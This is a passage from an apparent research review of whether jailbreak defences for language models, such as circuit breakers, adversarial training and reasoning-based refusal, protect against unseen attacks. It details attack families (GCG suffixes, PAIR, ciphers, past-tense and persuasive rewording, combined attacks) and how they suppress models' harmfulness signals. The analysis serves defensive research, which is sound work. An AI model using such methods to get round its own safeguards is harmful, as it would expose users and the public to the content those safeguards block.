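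MIXAT did much better. Its at-least-one ASR was 25% on Llama 3 8B, 15% on Qwen2.5 14B and 7.5% on Qwen2.5 32B. On Zephyr, the paper's text gives 12.5% but its table gives 15%, a difference of one behaviour. The training included no GCG suffixes, but it included embedding shifts, which already gave CAT strong protection against GCG. TAP and PAIR are similar to the persuasive rewordings in the training data. MIXAT therefore shows that combining two kinds of training can protect against a wide range of related attacks. The test included no ciphers, translations or multi-turn conversations, so it provides little evidence about attacks unlike those covered by either kind of training.

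Along with this gain, the models refused more harmless requests. After MIXAT training, Llama 3 8B answered 40.0% of the XSTest requests, compared with 84.4% after training on persuasion alone. For Qwen2.5 32B, the figures were 47.2% and 92.0%. Some of MIXAT's advantage on new attacks would probably disappear if both training methods led to the same rate of over-refusal.

Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, found even less transfer, although their attacks were much more similar to each other. They wrote harmful requests as unfinished sentences, so that the natural next step was to continue the text. They sorted the endings into nine categories, such as those leading into a method, a numbered list or an example, and trained low-rank adapters on three of them to make the model break off and refuse.

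On Llama 3.1 8B, the tuning made endings that lead into a method much less effective, but it hardly changed the effectiveness of the other categories in the training data. Among the categories left out of training, only numbered lists became clearly less effective, and several became slightly more effective. The tuning helped more with complete requests than with the unfinished ones it was meant for.

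Kim and colleagues think the adapters learned to spot distinctive phrases. The start of a method is a useful clue to harm, but "for example" is a weak one because it appears in so much ordinary text. The task is also unusually difficult because the models tended to finish a sentence before refusing, and Kim and colleagues counted any harmful content before the refusal as a successful attack. Two of the nine categories were less effective than complete requests even before tuning, which left little room for improvement on them.

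On Qwen3 4B, the same tuning made attacks more successful. When the model refused, it did so sooner, but it produced harmful text more often and its writing got worse. Kim and colleagues point out that Qwen3 normally handles harmful requests by reinterpreting them safely instead of refusing, so the training targets didn't match its existing behaviour. Consistency training would avoid this mismatch.

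### Training on plain requests alone

Two other studies found broad protection without any jailbreaks in the training data. The first, Zhang and colleagues' *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, trained on 100 plain HarmBench requests and 1,000 harmless conversations, and held out another 100 requests. Each harmful request came with a refusal and a harmful response, which allowed a direct comparison between learning to refuse and learning not to produce the harmful response.

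Zhang and colleagues use the term *unlearning* for methods that strongly suppress harmful responses. Circuit breakers push the model's internal representation of a harmful response away from its original direction. RMU replaces that representation with a random one. Safe Unlearning directly lowers the probability of the harmful response and trains the model on refusals. DPO can have a similar effect, depending on its settings.

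The table gives ASR on the held-out requests and the share of harmless XSTest requests refused. The templates are ten human-written jailbreaks.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: templates | GCG | PAIR | XSTest refused | Mistral 7B: templates | GCG | PAIR | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless data only | 67.8% | 73% | 80% | 4.0% | 74.2% | 87% | 73% | 2.8% |
| Refusal examples | 54.3% | 68% | 69% | 4.4% | 27.3% | 84% | 65% | 5.6% |
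| DPO, high $\beta$ | 24.1% | 34% | 48% | 8.8% | 7.7% | 28% | 41% | 17.6% |
| DPO, low $\beta$ | 0.2% | 2% | 14% | 35.6% | 0.4% | 1% | 25% | 24.4% |
| RMU | 0.5% | 8% | 9% | 11.6% | 14.6% | 23% | 52% | 2.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.9% | 3% | 7% | 5.2% | 7.4% | 1% | 19% | 10.0% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 4% | 15% | 29.6% | 1.7% | 5% | 26% | 7.2% |

Ordinary refusal training barely reduced GCG's success rate on Llama, from 73% to 68%. Circuit breakers reduced it to 3% with the same 100 requests. The training data contained no attacks, so this difference is strong evidence that the training objective can matter as much as the choice of attacks.

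The two versions of DPO show how much the strength of the training matters. With $h$ defined as for CAPO, DPO minimises, for one example,

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\beta h}\big)$$

If $\beta$ is 1, this loss falls to about 0.01 once the refusal has become 100 times more likely relative to the harmful response. If $\beta$ is 0.1, that ratio has to grow by a factor of about $10^{20}$ to reach the same loss, so training keeps increasing it for much longer. On Llama, lowering $\beta$ cut GCG's success rate from 34% to 2% but raised refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 8.8% to 35.6%.

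The results for perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text, were similar. On harmful responses to the held-out requests, Llama's perplexity was 1.7 after training on harmless data, 2.2 after DPO with a high $\beta$ and over 800,000 after DPO with a low $\beta$. The low-$\beta$ model had become very unlikely to write these responses, even though they were not in its training data.

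Zhang and colleagues attribute this generalisation to harmful responses being more alike than jailbreak prompts are. Many harmful responses begin with the same eager phrases, and responses about different crimes can share some practical steps. Harmful and harmless responses also formed separate clusters in the original models' activations, even without the requests that prompted them. A change to the model that affects one harmful response could therefore affect similar ones too.

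Despite high perplexity, a model may still know the underlying facts and merely avoid the usual way of presenting them. Consistent with this, PAIR remained the most successful attack on most of the unlearned models, often with open-ended requests such as a persuasive essay against a group of people. Such an essay can take many forms and has no standard set of steps to suppress. According to Peng and colleagues, attackers publicly broke the circuit-breaker defence within hours of its release, so low success rates for these attacks don't mean that a defence will withstand others.

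Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, needed even less data. Their method leaves the model's weights frozen and learns to turn some of its attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer, up or down. The method picks 20% of them and multiplies each one's output by a factor $\alpha$ that depends on the prompt:

$$\hat{o} = \alpha\,o, \qquad \tfrac{1}{5} < \alpha < 5$$

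where $o$ is the head's original output. The direction of the output stays the same and only its strength changes. Training selects the heads and learns the factors together, with about 10,000 parameters in all.

The main experiment used 30 examples, half harmful and half harmless. The harmful half contained equal numbers of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts. In a second experiment, all 15 harmful examples were plain requests. The table shows the average share of harmful prompts that five models rejected:

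| Test attack | No defence | Trained on plain requests | Trained on all three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | 57% | 94% | 89% |
| GCG | 70% | 96% | 98% |
| PAIR | 49% | 94% | 92% |
| All nine kinds of test prompt | 71.2% | 96.4% | 96.6% |

Training on plain requests worked about as well as training on the mixture, and better against human-written jailbreaks, even though the mixture included five of those. Training only on human-written jailbreaks gave an average of 98.3%, and training only on GCG gave 97.2%. The choice of attack family hardly mattered here, although it made a large difference in *MIXAT*'s table.

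The test is less varied than the average suggests. One of the nine kinds of test prompt is the plain request, and six of the others search for strings of tokens, as GCG does. If attacks that share a mechanism are grouped together, the eight attacks form three families. The undefended models also rejected 71% of the prompts, so the rejection rate had little room to rise. The fall in the share of prompts that got through, from 29% to under 4%, is more informative.

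Obidov and colleagues chose their settings on a validation set that contained human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts. The plain-request experiment seems to have reused those settings, in which case neither attack family was completely held out. Because PAIR played no part in training or validation, the rise from 49% to 94% is the study's best evidence of transfer.

### What could reconcile the results?

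The disagreement is clearest in the studies that trained models on undisguised requests. The table compares how often attacks succeeded before and after this training. For AttentionSwitch, it shows the share of prompts that the models did not reject.

| Method | Model | Test attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples, Jiang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | WildJailbreak | 71% | 58% |
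| Refusal examples, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | GCG | 73% | 68% |
| Circuit breakers, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | GCG | 73% | 3% |
| CAT, tested in *MIXAT* | Zephyr 7B | GCG | 85% | 5% |
| AttentionSwitch, Obidov and colleagues | Average of five | GCG | 30% | 4% |

Ordinary refusal examples generalise less well to new attacks because they teach the model to refuse after a particular kind of text, and a disguise changes that text. Circuit breakers act on the harmful response, which stays similar under many disguises. CAT trains the model to refuse even while an attack is shifting its representation of the request. Both methods leave the model less able to rely on the exact wording.

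AttentionSwitch complicates this explanation because it uses the same loss as ordinary refusal training. However, it can change less of the model. It can only strengthen or weaken the signals from existing attention heads, so it has little capacity to learn new rules about wording. It may instead make the model's existing refusal behaviour easier to trigger, which would work for disguised requests if the model already partly detects that they are harmful.

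Low-rank adapters can change a model much more freely than AttentionSwitch can. Obidov and colleagues also trained rank-16 adapters on the 30 mixed examples. With these adapters, the models rejected 95.6% of harmful prompts on average but answered only 67.6% of ordinary harmless requests, compared with 97.7% with AttentionSwitch. Results varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 79% of harmful prompts, fewer than before training, while OpenChat 3.5 rejected almost all harmful prompts and answered 1% of harmless ones. The team did not try training adapters on plain requests alone, and a learning rate of 0.0002 for eight epochs may have been a poor choice for so few examples. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that LoRA training would transfer as AttentionSwitch training did.

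The objective can't explain everything either. The persuasion-trained models in *MIXAT* used a loss that lowers the probability of harmful responses, yet GCG still worked on about half or more of the behaviours. That training may have been too weak, since Zephyr still complied with 17.5% of plain requests afterwards, compared with 1% or less for most of the unlearned models. Zhang and colleagues' two versions of DPO show that a similar difference in strength can greatly affect transfer.

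Another difference is whether the attacker worked against the trained model. In the main test of AttentionSwitch, the attacks seem to have targeted the undefended models, and Obidov and colleagues then reused the same prompts on the defended ones. When they ran GCG and PAIR directly against models trained on plain requests, rejection fell:

| Attack | Reused prompts | Attack on the trained model |
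|---|---|---|
| GCG | 96% | 89% |
| PAIR | 94% | 82% |

The share of PAIR prompts that got through tripled, from 6% to 18%. It was still far below the 51% for the undefended models, so most of the improvement was real. But comparing AttentionSwitch's main results with those of studies that attacked the trained model would exaggerate AttentionSwitch's advantage.

Some, but not all, of the apparent transfer comes from models refusing more requests in general. DPO with a low $\beta$ and Safe Unlearning made Llama refuse about a third of XSTest's harmless requests, and MIXAT made the same family of models refuse more than half. Circuit breakers raised Llama's refusals only from 4.0% to 5.2%, and AttentionSwitch trained on plain requests raised the five-model average from 8.6% to 10.3%. None of these studies tested harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, which the models may refuse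 much more often.

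## Why does the protection not extend further?

Researchers have several explanations for why training against some attacks can give so little protection against others. The explanations can all be partly true, but they suggest different remedies, such as more varied training prompts or responses that work through a request before refusing it.

### Safety training covers less than the model understands

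Most later work starts from an explanation in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). A language model learns to read from an enormous and varied collection of text, but its safety training uses a much smaller one. The model can therefore understand many kinds of prompt that its safety training never covered, and its refusals don't extend to them. Wei and colleagues call this *mismatched generalisation*.

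If this explanation is right, a disguised request will work only on a model that can understand it. Wei and colleagues tried 32 harmful requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and symbols. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read them. It complied with 3% and gave unclear responses to 91%. GPT-4, the more capable model, could read Base64 and complied with 34%, but with only 3% of the same requests in plain English. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models won't solve the problem by themselves, and that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call *safety-capability parity*.

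Their results also show how narrow a fix can be. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. One role-play template worked for 75% of the requests on GPT-4 and for none on Claude. Claude also refused a harmless request in the role-play format, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the style. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks tested still succeeded.

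Attacks that a model mostly resists separately can also succeed when combined. On Claude v1.3, three simple attacks succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of the requests. An attacker who tried them in turn could have succeeded on at most 54%, but a single prompt that combined them succeeded on 66%. The difference is only about four requests, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also reports evidence for mismatched generalisation from combined attacks. Developers can't train on every combination, since even ten techniques can be combined in more than 1,000 ways.

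Wei and colleagues also describe a second cause of jailbreaks, *competing objectives*. Training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text naturally, as well as for being safe, and an attack can make these goals conflict. For example, instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25% of the requests with GPT-4, while the reverse instructions worked on none. Mismatched generalisation doesn't explain this, because the prompts are in plain English, which safety training certainly covers.

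The main weakness of mismatched generalisation as an explanation is that it does little to predict which prompts safety training won't cover. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the commercial models' training data, so their evidence is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the idea by considering which domains of language a model's training covers, but says the specific reasons for these failures remain poorly understood. Coverage can't fully explain the failures either, since Zhang and colleagues got far better protection from circuit breakers than from ordinary refusal examples with the same 100 plain requests.

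### Training prompts cover too little of natural language

Hu and colleagues formalise the idea of poor coverage and propose a remedy. They attribute the failures of adversarial training to two errors. The *optimisation error* comes from failing to find the most damaging change near a given training prompt. The *approximation error* comes from training on prompts that poorly represent all the prompts that could lead to a harmful response. Methods such as CAT, which shifts the embeddings of the training prompts, mainly reduce the optimisation error. A past-tense request can still get through because it is ordinary English unlike anything in the training set.

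Reducing the approximation error requires a large supply of natural prompts that draw harmful responses. Most language models write from left to right, so they can answer a prompt but aren't designed to work back from an answer to the prompt. A *diffusion language model* can fill in missing text anywhere, including the text before a given response. *Distributional adversarial training* (DAT) makes use of this:

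1. Start with a harmful response for each of 100 HarmBench training behaviours.
2. Use the diffusion model LLaDA 8B to generate 1,000 prompts that could have led to each response.
3. Try these on the model that needs protection, and keep the 16 per behaviour that draw the most harmful answers, or 1,600 in all.
4. Run CAT on the selected prompts, so that the model learns to refuse them even when an attack shifts their embeddings.

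Hu and colleagues also modified CAT. They limited the number of attack steps instead of the size of the shift, removed the thresholds that clamped the loss, and penalised the model for changing its predictions on harmless prompts.

#### The theorem

For a harmful response $y$, let $q(\cdot\mid y)$ be the true distribution of prompts that lead to it, and let $p(\cdot\mid y)$ be the diffusion model's version. $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ is the average worst-case loss over the true prompts, and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ is the average over the diffusion model's prompts. The theorem assumes that the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and that the two distributions are close:

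$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid y),\,p(\cdot\mid y)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \big|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

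For a single harmful response, replacing the true prompts with the diffusion model's changes the average loss by at most $2M$ times the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions, because the loss stays between $-M$ and $M$. Averaging over all harmful responses gives the bound. If $M$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the bound is 10, which is the full width of the loss's range, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

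The theorem doesn't establish that $\varepsilon$ is small. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ directly, because nobody has the true distribution of prompts. $\varepsilon$ could well be close to 1, since slight differences in word choice add up over a whole prompt. The theorem also compares two averages at fixed parameters $\theta$, so it doesn't show that training on 1,600 prompts makes either average low.

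Even a low average wouldn't rule out jailbreaks, because an attacker can choose a very rare prompt, such as a request in an obscure cipher, that contributes almost nothing to the average over natural language. The experiments also depart from the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the loss stays between $-M$ and $M$. Clipping would ensure this, but Hu and colleagues removed the thresholds that did something similar in CAT. They also trained on the most effective 1.6% of the diffusion model's prompts, which have a different distribution from the one in the theorem.

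#### The results

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama 3 8B on 100 JailbreakBench behaviours. "Random changes" alters capital letters and scrambles words, and "plain, resampled" repeats the undisguised request. Both used 1,000 tries per behaviour. "Diffusion" uses prompts generated the same way as DAT's training prompts.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random changes | Plain, resampled | Diffusion | At least one |
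|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MIXAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| **DAT** | **8%** | **8%** | **0%** | **2%** | **32%** | **36%** |

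DAT's at-least-one ASR was 36%, less than half the 77% for the next best method, MIXAT with GCG. On Qwen2.5 14B, the figures were 18% and 75%. DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from the diffusion attack, however, which was a familiar attack for DAT and a new one for every other method. Without it, the at-least-one ASR on Llama would be somewhere between 8% and 18% for DAT and between 4% and 10% for MIXAT with GCG. (The combined rate can't be lower than the highest single rate or higher than the sum of them all.)

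The diffusion attack may still find weaknesses that the other attacks miss. Its prompts that worked on Llama 3 8B also worked on five other models much more often than GCG's did, which suggests that they exploit weaknesses common to many models. But these tests don't include past-tense or translated requests, the failures that motivated the method. Results on those requests would be better evidence of whether DAT covers natural language as a whole.

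Both parts of DAT seem necessary. When Hu and colleagues trained on the diffusion prompts without shifting the embeddings, random changes still succeeded on 88% of behaviours. CAT alone stopped the random changes but not the diffusion prompts.

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of training prompts per behaviour. Increasing it from 1 to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered stayed at around 40%. The extra prompts reduce sampling error, which the theorem leaves out. They don't change $\varepsilon$, because it depends on the diffusion model and all the prompts come from the same one. Hu and colleagues nevertheless take the result as support for the theorem.

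Another experiment compared training on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 prompts for each behaviour with training on the 16 least effective. At similar levels of over-refusal, the model resisted the diffusion attack on 78% of behaviours with the most effective prompts and 39% with the least effective. Training on one well-chosen prompt per behaviour gave 46%, more than training on the 16 least effective. Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts must come from the natural region of language that leads to harmful responses. A simpler reading is that a model learns little from prompts it already refuses. The experiment selected prompts by how well they worked, so it can't separate the effect of naturalness from that of effectiveness.

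### Transfer within one family can be predicted

Protection within a single attack family may follow a simpler rule. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* how long the training suffixes must be to protect a model against longer ones. A longer suffix gives an attacker more tokens to manipulate, but it also takes more time and memory to generate during training.

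They proved a result for a much simpler system. The prompt contains $N$ worked examples of a linear regression problem, followed by a new input whose value the model must predict. The attacker adds $M$ more examples and can shift each of their inputs by a limited distance to make the prediction as wrong as possible. After training with $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples, the model's error under an attack with $M_{\text{test}}$ is at most

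$$c_1 d \;+\; c_2\,\frac{d^2}{N} \;+\; c_3 N^2 \left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}$$

where $d$ is the number of values in each input and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants. Only the last term depends on the lengths, through the fourth power of the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. For a test length of 120:

| Training length | $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ | Fourth power |
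|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 2.19 | 23.04 |

The last term is 256 times as large for the shorter training length. As a rule of thumb, the ratio also implies that if an attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the developer only has to double the training length to keep the same bound.

The proof covers a system much simpler than a real chat model, with a single attention layer and no non-linear steps, that predicts a number instead of writing text. Its attacker shifts inputs smoothly and aims for any wrong answer, while a real attacker chooses tokens from a vocabulary and wants a particular harmful response. The result is also an upper bound on the error, with unspecified constants, so the actual error could be much lower and follow a different pattern.

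Fu and colleagues tested the ratio on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained low-rank adapters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked each model with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When the test attack was also GCG, the ratio's correlation with ASR was above 0.7 on every model. This supports the idea that training on short suffixes can protect against longer ones. It is weaker evidence for the square root, because many formulas that rise with the test length and fall with the training length would also correlate well with ASR.

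Other suffix attacks fitted the pattern less well. On Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ. For AmpleGCG and the suffix attack called AutoDAN (distinct from the genetic method of the same name), training often reduced ASR to almost nothing, which left little variation for the ratio to explain. Even so, training on 20-token suffixes lowered ASR by at least 30% in every suffix test. It took about 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 for 50-token suffixes.

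Longer suffixes gave no extra protection against PAIR, which rewrites the request instead of adding a suffix:

| Model | No adversarial training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |

Suffix training helped against PAIR, but almost all of the gain came with the shortest suffixes. Training with 20-token suffixes also reduced the success rate of DeepInception, which hides the request in layers of fiction, from 76% on Vicuna and 89% on Qwen to zero. The theorem can't explain either result, since neither attack uses a suffix. Fu and colleagues compared the general quality of the models' answers but didn't measure over-refusal, so some of this protection could come from refusing elaborate stories of any kind.

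### The model refuses without using what it knows

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues that chat models often know enough to recognise a disguised request as harmful, but that training them to give short refusals encourages them to rely on superficial cues instead of that knowledge.

The researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on a mix of plain harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. They used two datasets, a small one with 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests and a large one with 5,000 and 30,000. GPT-4o wrote the responses. The main test used four attacks that were not in the training data: human-written templates, a cipher-style prompt called SelfCipher, past-tense requests and persuasive rewording.

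To test whether the models had knowledge they weren't using, Wang and colleagues sampled up to 128 responses to each attacked prompt and counted the attack as a failure if any response was safe. With 64 responses from the 8B model trained on the large dataset, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 45.5% to 5.0% for templates, from 58.0% to 16.5% for SelfCipher, from 50.0% to 20.0% for the past tense and from 92.0% to 32.0% for persuasion.

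This test is very generous to the model. If a model refused an attacked prompt only 5% of the time, a single attempt would succeed 95% of the time, but the chance that all 64 independent responses were harmful would be only $0.95^{64}$, or about 4%. The results show that the model can sometimes respond safely to most of these prompts, but not that it recognises them as harmful. For about a third of the persuasive prompts, none of its 64 responses was safe. A real attacker who can resample needs only one harmful response.

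#### Training on reasoned responses

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose training the model to reason about each request before answering. They gave GPT-4o the harmful requests along with guidelines for thinking through them. The guidelines required several steps, regular checks on the reasoning, a safety score for each step and a final answer that took the scores into account. Other models filtered out responses that ignored the guidelines or failed to refuse. Wang and colleagues removed the guidelines from the prompts before training, so the model learned to reason this way without them, and users see only its final answer.

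The table compares ASR after training on plain refusals and on reasoned responses, with one response per prompt.

| Attack | 8B, refusals: small set | Large set | 8B, reasoned: small set | Large set | 70B, refusals: large set | 70B, reasoned: large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Templates | 31.5% | 45.5% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
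| SelfCipher | 50.0% | 58.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 66.0% | 50.0% | 19.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasion | 84.0% | 92.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |

Reasoned responses transferred better than plain refusals to every unseen attack. More data also helped the reasoning models, whereas on the 8B refusal model, three of the four attacks became more successful when the dataset grew. But the comparison between dataset sizes isn't quite fair to plain refusals, because harmful requests made up 24% of the small dataset and 14% of the large one.

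Training on reasoning alone was not always enough. In a separate experiment on an 8B model with the small dataset, template attacks succeeded 30.0% of the time after training on step-by-step reasoning, compared with 31.5% after training on plain refusals. Adding the checks and scores lowered the rate to 11.0%, and requiring the answer to follow the scores lowered it to 4.5%. In one example, a model trained without this last requirement gave its own draft a safety score of zero and then produced the harmful answer anyway. An inability to recognise harm therefore can't fully explain the failure.

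It's also unclear how much of the knowledge was the model's own. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the reasoning, so the smaller model may have learned new ways to analyse requests from it. The choice of teacher made a large difference. With the same basic guidelines, persuasion attacks succeeded on 44% of prompts when GPT-4o wrote the training responses and on 80% when a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 did.

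*Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, predicted that guidelines on historical context and the user's intent would help against past-tense and persuasion attacks. The later version tested a wider set of guidelines, and ASR on the 8B model fell from 17% to 12% for the past tense and from 44% to 30% for persuasion. Wang and colleagues chose these additions after seeing which attacks still worked, so the second set of results is a weaker test of unseen attacks than the first. The PAIR result has the same limitation. PAIR succeeded on 68% of prompts against the 8B reasoning model, and the researchers examined the successful attacks before writing a guideline about invented roles and scenarios. Adding it to each prompt cut the rate to 14%.

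Methods that act on a model's internal representations transferred even further. Starting from the chat version of Llama 3 8B, training on reasoned responses reduced the attack success rate from 21% to 6% for past-tense attacks and from 32% to 26% for persuasion attacks. Circuit breakers reduced these rates to 2% and 4%, and latent adversarial training (LAT) reduced both to 2%. However, the LAT model answered only 80% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 92% for the reasoning model and 95% for the original.

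### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a similar approach for its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI blames jailbreaks and over-refusal partly on models having to answer immediately, and partly on their having to infer the rules from labelled examples. Deliberative alignment teaches models the rules directly. OpenAI puts the relevant safety policy in the prompt, has a reasoning model respond, and then removes the policy and trains on the reasoning and the answer. It then uses reinforcement learning with a reward model that is given the policies.

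Deliberative alignment could reduce mismatched generalisation. In OpenAI's example, o1 receives an encoded request, decodes it in its reasoning and checks the plain version against the policy before refusing. It can therefore refuse without having been trained to refuse requests in that code. OpenAI reports that the method generalises well to safety scenarios outside the training distribution, and that o1 is better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. But o1 and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment.

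Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested a version of the method on small open models. They trained low-rank adapters on a stronger teacher model's reasoning and refusals, then ran the PAIR attack against two of the models. PAIR's success rate fell from 88% to 68% on Llama 3.2 1B and from 68% to 18% on Qwen2.5 7B. PAIR adapts its prompts to the model's replies, so the Qwen result is fairly strong evidence of transfer. The smaller Llama model improved much less, and the paper doesn't show whether this was due to its size, its teacher or something else.

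Other results in the paper suggest that the new behaviour is unreliable. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight responses to each harmful prompt. For many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try, more than half of the eight responses were safe. Unlike Wang and colleagues' test, this one requires a majority of safe responses, so one chance refusal isn't enough to pass.

One paper traces the failures to the model as it was before safety training. The original and trained models' internal representations of a response were more similar when the response was unsafe. Choosing the least similar of eight responses cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 28% to 35% on three sets of harmful prompts, averaged over 42 combinations of teacher and student. The same selection had almost no effect on models with ordinary instruction tuning. It also lowered accuracy by 8% on school mathematics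 and 11% on general knowledge, more than the "minimal loss" the paper describes. The similarity suggests that old behaviour survives alongside the new reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the old behaviour causes the unsafe answers.

A stronger teacher didn't reliably produce a safer student, even though larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses themselves. This is evidence against the idea that good reasoning examples are enough. The student also has to use the reasoning consistently, and supervised training on correct examples doesn't guarantee that. Choosing among eight responses still cut ASR by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning didn't remove the problem either.

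### Do different attacks share a mechanism?

If jailbreaks worked in unrelated ways inside a model, we would have little reason to expect training on one family of them to help with another. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) compared the internal effects of up to 26 types of jailbreak on seven open chat models.

For each type of jailbreak, they ran harmful requests with and without it and averaged the difference in the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. This average is a *jailbreak vector*, the direction in which the jailbreak moves the model's internal state. On the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the vectors for different attacks were fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66. Two control vectors, one for an ineffective translation attack and one for the concept of happiness, were much less similar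 to the rest.

Ball and colleagues then took prompts that had already succeeded and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the activations while the model responded. A vector from one type of attack usually stopped other types too, even when one type used meaningless suffixes and the other used readable instructions. To see whether the attacks worked by hiding the harm in a request, they calculated a harmfulness direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless questions, then removed it from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the test. The table shows how many of the previously successful prompts still worked on average.

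| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same vector without the harmfulness direction | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

On most models, the vectors lost much of their effect when the harmfulness direction was removed from them. Suppressing the harmfulness signal therefore seems to be a large part of what these attacks have in common. It isn't the only part, because the vectors still worked better than random ones after the removal, and on MPT 7B they worked almost as well as before. The amount of suppression also didn't predict how often an attack succeeded, as some attacks lowered the harmfulness signal only slightly and still had very high success rates.

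The subtraction test may overstate how far the attacks share a mechanism. Most jailbreak vectors point partly away from the harmfulness direction, so subtracting one makes the model represent any prompt as more harmful. Ball and colleagues found that adding the harmfulness direction could make models refuse harmless questions. A general push towards refusal would stop many jailbreaks even if they worked in different ways. The similarity between the vectors is better evidence of a common mechanism, because it doesn't depend on subtraction.

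The study also left out Base64, simple ciphers and multi-turn attacks. Encoded requests are the clearest examples of mismatched generalisation, so they are the most likely to work differently from the attacks it included. A model might decode such a request well enough to answer it without forming the usual signal that it is harmful.

If attacks share a mechanism, repairing the harmfulness signal against one should protect against many. Fine-tuning can fail to provide this wider protection because it rewards the model only for refusing the training prompts, which the model can learn to do by spotting a particular disguise, leaving the signal unrepaired. ReFAT and circuit breakers leave less room for this shortcut because they act on the model's internal representations.

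Wang and colleagues have some evidence for this account from two-dimensional plots of their models' internal representations. After ordinary refusal training, plain harmful requests were clearly separate from harmless ones, but unseen attacks overlapped with the harmless requests. In models trained with circuit breakers, LAT or reasoned responses, the unseen attacks mostly lay closer to the plain harmful requests. These are only plots of one or a few layers, and the models had different starting points and training data. A stronger test would train one model on a single attack family and measure its harmfulness signal on another family before and after training. If the signal didn't recover on the second family, the model had probably learned to recognise the disguise.

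## What can a test on held-out attacks fail to show?

Suppose a developer has kept whole attack families and behaviours out of training, and none of the held-out attacks succeeds. This is good evidence that the model resists similar attacks, but it doesn't show how the model would fare against someone who studies the defence and looks for a way round it.

A held-out attack is new to the model, but whoever chose it did so without regard to the defence. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all attacks that people could use and $H$ is the set in the test, then

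$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{ASR}(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in H} \mathrm{ASR}(a)$$

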